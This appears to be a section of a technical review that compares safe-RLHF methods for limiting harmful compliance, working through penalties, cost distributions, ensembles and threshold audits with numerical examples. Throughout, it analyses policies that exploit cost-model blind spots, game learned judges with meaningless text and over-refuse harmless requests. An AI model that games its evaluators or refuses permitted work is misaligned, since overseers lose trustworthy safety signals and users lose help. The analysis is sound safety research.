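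### A fixed penalty on the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps the limit on the average and drops the adjustable multiplier. Its training objective is

maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[Ĉ] − τ, 0),

with λ fixed and a KL penalty added in practice. The penalty applies only while the average is above the threshold. The accompanying theorem states that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, the best policy under this objective exceeds the threshold by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the threshold.

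The best policy that satisfies the constraint incurs no penalty, so the penalised optimum must score at least as well, and its penalty cannot exceed its advantage in reward. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, that advantage is at most R_max, and the theorem's limit of ε follows. But the theorem allows rewards from −R_max to R_max, where the advantage can be twice as large, so the guaranteed limit should be 2ε. For example, if R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, then λ = 10. An answer with a reward of 1 that exceeds the threshold by 0.15 scores −0.5 after the penalty, which beats an answer within the threshold that has a reward of −1. The mistake does not matter in practice, because developers could double λ to restore the limit of ε.

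The certificate again covers only the average estimated cost. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint holds in expectation. They don't limit the cost of each answer because they think doing so would make training brittle. They set λ by experiment instead of by the formula.

Once a fixed λ is larger than the multiplier that the Lagrangian method would find, both methods have the same best policy. In the worked example, that multiplier is 0.70. At λ = 0.5, the fixed penalty is too weak and the policy complies with 27% of harmful requests, while at any λ above 0.70 it complies with 10%. A cost model that overestimates the cost of harmless answers would therefore cause the same over-refusal under either method. A fixed λ does help when the cost model's scores are so high that no policy can meet the threshold, because λ cannot grow without limit.

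So any lasting difference between the two methods' policies should come mostly from the new cost model, the classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on labels alone. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score above 0.5, whereas an unbounded cost would give no such guarantee.

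People compared the new policy with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, which included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They judged the new policy more harmless on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455, with 40 ties. They also judged the new policy more helpful, by 602 to 503. Its lead on harmlessness was smaller against the two policies from Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method, at 554 to 509 against one and 127 to 97 against the other, with 948 ties in the second comparison.

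The jailbreak result is more dramatic but less reliable. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, a classifier judged 106 of the new policy's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. The same classifier had supplied the new policy's training signal, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would score just as well.

Human verdicts on XSTest make it possible to compare the two error rates. Safe RLHF's combined score of 0.89 does not separate them, but the published counts do.

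| Policy | Harmless prompts handled wrongly (of 250) | Harmful prompts handled wrongly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 29 (11.6%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 25 (10.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |

The new policy roughly halved unsafe compliance, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in fifty. The difference of four harmless prompts could easily be chance. These figures are reassuring, since the classifier's strict labelling rule could have increased refusals. But XSTest's harmless prompts may be too clearly harmless to show that effect. A borderline request, such as that of the novelist who wanted a realistic way to pick a lock, would be a harder test.

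### Penalising each unsafe answer

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), swaps the order of two operations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages the costs and then ignores a total below the threshold. RePO ignores every cost below zero and then averages what is left:

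maximise E[R] − λ · E[max(Ĉ, 0)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of +5, RePO counts them as 0 and 5, so the policy is still penalized for the second. Every answer in a training batch affects the policy through its reward, and answers scored as unsafe also affect it through their cost. The penalty weight λ rises in proportion to the average penalty until it reaches a cap, and it never falls.

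The table applies this to the worked example, with λ at its cap of 2. The "average limit" columns give the results for the ordinary constraint.

| Cost error | Average limit: unsafe compliance | Average limit: over-refusal | RePO: unsafe compliance | RePO: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Complying with harmless requests costs 1 too much | under 0.1% | 40% | 0.2% | 12% |
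| Complying with one harmless request in ten costs +4 | 9% | 20% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Complying with half of the harmful requests costs −2 | 54% | 12% | 44% | 12% |

RePO ignores errors that stay on the safe side of zero, which removes the worst case of over-refusal in the second row. Harm that the cost model misses also no longer offsets harm that it detects, so the policy almost never complies with the requests it recognises as harmful. The policy still complies with 88% of the hidden half. RePO can do slightly worse than the average limit on harm that the cost model partly detects. If the cost model scored compliance with the hidden requests at −1, the average limit would reduce that compliance to 78%, but RePO would leave it at 88% because a cost of −1 carries no penalty.

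When only scores above zero are penalized, the result depends heavily on where the cost model puts zero, and noise becomes a problem. Suppose every answer to a harmless request has a true cost of −1 and the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of these answers score above zero, and the average penalty is about 0.4 even though none of them is harmful. Safe scores no longer cancel these false alarms, so λ climbs to its cap. The cap, which the developers have to choose, then largely determines how strict the policy is.

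Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with RePO, using the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows the share of answers each judge rated safe and the change in average reward.

| Model and method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
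| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The two judges scored answers to different test prompts, so the gap between 96% and 72% does not measure what the cost model missed. GPT-4's scores are good evidence that RePO reduced real harm, because GPT-4 was not part of the training signal and scored RePO more than 20 points above Safe RLHF on both models. In a separate run that began with an acceptable average cost but nearly half of the answers unsafe, the ordinary constraint did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

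Peng and colleagues also treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but their Alpaca-7B baseline was a model that the Safe RLHF team had already published, so other training choices differed too. They report having to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to stop the policies from producing meaningless text that the two learned models might score well. RePO does not protect against that kind of exploitation. The main results do not measure over-refusal, and a rise in average reward does not rule it out.

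### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the entire distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy, meaning that the trained policy may not exceed any cost level more often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy's answers cost −2 in 90% of cases and +4 in the rest, an average of −1.4. A policy whose answers cost −3 in 95% of cases and +12 in the rest has a better average, −2.25, but fails the test because its costs sometimes exceed +4 and the reference policy's never do.

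Developers can check dominance from samples by sorting both sets of costs and comparing them position by position. RAD treats this comparison as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the least movement, and smooths it so that training can follow its gradient. Developers can also give some positions more weight to control a family of risk measures, such as the average cost of the worst tenth of answers.

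Dominance is unaffected by a misplaced zero or a stretched scale in the cost model, because adding 4 to every cost, or doubling every cost, changes both distributions in the same way and leaves their order intact. The arbitrary zero of a ranking score therefore matters much less. In the blind spot example, the hidden harm drops out of both sides of the comparison, so it no longer loosens the limit on visible harm. The hidden harm remains, however, because the cost model scores it as safe for both policies.

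The choice of reference policy replaces the choice of threshold. The reference policy in the worked example complies with half of all harmful requests, so dominance alone would let the trained policy do the same. Reducing compliance to the 10% that the threshold achieved would require a safer reference policy.

According to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, RAD produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and kept helpfulness competitive. However, giving more weight to the worst answers could increase over-refusal, because the highest estimated costs include false alarms, such as the murder refusal that scored 0.985, as well as the most harmful answers. Putting more weight on these costs gives the policy a stronger incentive to avoid whatever the cost model scores as harmful.

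### Adjusting λ without retraining

Chittepu and colleagues freeze the language model and apply the constraint when it generates answers. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), finds λ from a small set of prompts and then ranks candidate answers by R − λĈ. The simplest version uses best-of-n sampling.

This makes errors easier to correct. If developers find that the cost model misjudges a topic, they can replace it and recompute λ with a one-dimensional search, without another training run. Best-of-n also limits how far a policy can exploit an error in the cost model, since choosing among n answers makes any one answer at most n times as likely. With n = 10, the disguised harmful answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time would be the final answer about 10% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for a policy trained at β = 0.1.

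LARA's λ depends on its calibration prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may send different ones. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times, computing λ for each resample and using one of the higher values, but they do not analyse this safeguard. A higher λ would make the system stricter for every user, so it would also add refusals where the cost model overestimates harm. The safeguard protects only against an unlucky set of calibration prompts, because every resample uses the same cost model.

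LARA was tested on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with 1,024 BeaverTails prompts and the Safe RLHF team's unified models as judges. Best-of-n with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen, but fully trained Safe RLHF policies did better.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-n answers, by contrast, hardly changed between λ = 0, the calibrated value of 0.6 and a much stricter 2. Chittepu and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o-mini seems to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models. Another explanation is that the cost model was choosing between answers whose real harm was about the same. GPT-4o-mini can evidently detect some differences in harm, because its harmlessness ratings rose steadily with λ for CD-Q, a method that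 steers the text word by word. Human ratings of the same answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

All of these methods accept the cost model's score as it stands. An alternative is to estimate how uncertain the score is, usually by training several models and seeing where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how a policy should use such an ensemble of reward models. They replace the reward with

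−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the members' scores r. With a large β this is close to the plain average of the scores, and with a very small β it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals their average minus the variance divided by 2β.

The same reasoning carries over to costs with the sign reversed, so that disagreement makes an answer look more harmful. For a normal distribution, the pessimistic cost is

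average Ĉ + λ · variance / (2β).

At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 across the cost models' estimates adds 5 points to the cost. Strong optimisation requires a very pessimistic cost estimate, because a weak KL penalty lets the policy move further towards answers that the models wrongly score as safe.

The formula for normal distributions can greatly overestimate the cost. If three cost models score an answer at −2, −2 and +4, this formula gives a cost of 60, while the exact formula gives 3.9. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in a ten-member ensemble of reward models, yet they recommend the normal-distribution formula as the default for small ensembles because a few models give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. With a low β, the highest cost in the ensemble looks like a safer choice than either the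 normal-distribution formula or a guess at the full distribution.

Taking the highest cost from several models misses fewer harmful requests but raises more false alarms. Suppose each of three cost models misses a fifth of harmful requests, scoring compliance at −2, and wrongly scores compliance with a tenth of harmless requests at +4. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of harmful requests, but at least one raises a false alarm on 27% of harmless requests. The table gives the best policy in the worked example for each way of combining the scores. In the last two rows, all three models miss the same fifth of harmful requests, but their false alarms are still independent.

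| Cost used in training | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 27% | 20% |
| Highest of three | 9% | 34% |
| Average of three | 11% | 23% |
| Highest of three, shared blind spot | 25% | 33% |
| Average of three, shared blind spot | 22% | 21% |

When the cost models make independent mistakes, using their highest score cuts unsafe compliance by two thirds but raises over-refusal from 20% to 34%. Using their average score reduces unsafe compliance almost as much, with far fewer unnecessary refusals. When the models share a blind spot, using the highest score still causes nearly all of the extra refusals but provides almost none of the safety benefit. The models agree on the answers they miss, so checking for disagreement between them doesn't reveal the error.

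The cost models in an ensemble are likely to share errors, because they usually learn from the same labels and often start from the same pretrained model. If annotators labelled disguised harm as safe, every model learns to treat it as safe. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments showing that ensembles of reward models can share failures, and that taking the worst score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

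*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds an ensemble without separate reward models. It trains several policies, each with a different part of the preference data left out. Each policy implies a reward for an answer, based on how much more likely it is to give that answer than the reference policy is, and the method optimises the lowest of these rewards. Leaving out different examples can expose judgments that rest on little data, but not a mistake that runs through all of the data.

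Disagreement can also reduce a score's influence instead of making it more pessimistic. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range as well as a score, and adjust the width of the range on held-out data so that it contains the true label about 90% of the time. They then use it in a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers to each prompt. In their illustration, a padded answer gets a dubious score of 20 and a good, short answer gets 8. The group average is 9, so the policy learns to avoid the good answer. Their method multiplies each answer's influence by

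signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the signal, the answer keeps a fifth of its influence.

When the cost model's estimate of an answer's harm is uncertain, pessimism and down-weighting have opposite effects. Pessimism treats the answer as dangerous, which increases refusals. Down-weighting moves the answer's cost closer to the group average, so the choice depends on reward. This would reduce over-refusal of harmless answers but would also allow harmful answers that are useful.

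Pan and colleagues tested their model on severity labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, so part of their evidence concerns harm. On the half of the test answers where each method was most confident, their predictions explained 98.5% of the variation in the labels, compared with 95.5% for the best rival and 85.0% for a random half without any uncertainty estimate. Although the abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment, the published experiments measure only these predictions and train no policy. They leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work, and point out that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy's answers move away from the calibration data, which is what happens when a policy exploits errors in the cost model.

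### New cost models between rounds

If all the cost models share a blind spot, fixing it requires new labels. Safe RLHF already collects new labels in each round to train a new cost model. Attacks that worked on the previous policy are a direct source of harmful answers that the old cost model may have missed.

In the worked example, unsafe compliance is roughly 10% plus 88% of the share of harmful requests that the cost model misses. Halving that share from 50% to 25% lowers unsafe compliance from 54% to 32%, more than any change to the threshold or to λ does. But red teaming corrects only the errors that the red team finds, and training the next policy will push it toward those that remain.

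New red-team data can increase over-refusal. If every role-play prompt in the data is an attack, the cost model may learn that role-play is harmful. Developers could guard against this by pairing each attack with a harmless prompt of the same form and having people label the answers to both. Adding the attacks to policy training also makes the ordinary constraint stricter. If the share of harmful requests rises from one half to three quarters, the same threshold of −1.7 allows the policy to comply with 6.7% of them instead of 10%.

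Safe RLHF changed too many other things between rounds to show how much updating the cost model contributed. A better test would train two second-round policies with otherwise identical settings, one against the old cost model and one against the new, and have people judge both on new attacks and harmless prompts.

### Auditing the threshold

Developers can also measure the cost model's average error. A stronger judge, such as a panel of experts, scores a random sample of the policy's answers on the cost model's scale. Subtracting the cost model's average score on those answers from the judge's gives an estimate of the harm that the cost model misses, and subtracting that estimate from τ gives a corrected threshold. Developers could also run HC-RLHF's t-test on the judge's scores, and the test would then apply to true harm, to the extent that those scores reflect it.

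A modest sample is enough to detect a large error. In the blind spot example, the cost model underestimates the cost of 22% of the policy's answers by 6 points. An audit of 300 answers would typically find an average underestimate of 1.3 points, with a margin of about 0.2 at 90% confidence, and the developers would know the policy had failed.

Resetting the threshold would not fix this error, though. The corrected threshold would be about −3, which no policy in the example can meet, and λ has no effect on the hidden requests anyway. Resetting the threshold does fully correct an error that is the same for every answer.

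Overestimating the cost of harmless answers falls between these cases, because audits only partly correct it. When the cost model scores helpful answers to harmless requests 1 too high, an audit finds that costs are 0.3 too high on average. Raising the threshold to −1.4 and retraining lowers over-refusal from 40% to about 22%, and further audits lower it only to about 21%. The retrained policy gives different answers from the audited one, so even a correct adjustment has to be checked again.

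Auditors would learn more by recording the cost model's errors separately for each topic and, within each topic, for refusals and helpful answers. If the errors are all about the same, a new threshold is enough. Otherwise, the cost model needs new labels where the errors differ most. Auditors would also have to deliberately sample some unlikely answers, because a trained policy rarely gives the helpful answers that its cost model wrongly penalized during training.

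The judge can introduce errors too. If GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness with harmlessness, as Chittepu and colleagues believe, it might rate a curt refusal as harmful because the refusal is unhelpful. An audit using this judge would then overestimate the harm from a cautious policy, and the corrected threshold would make the policy even more cautious.
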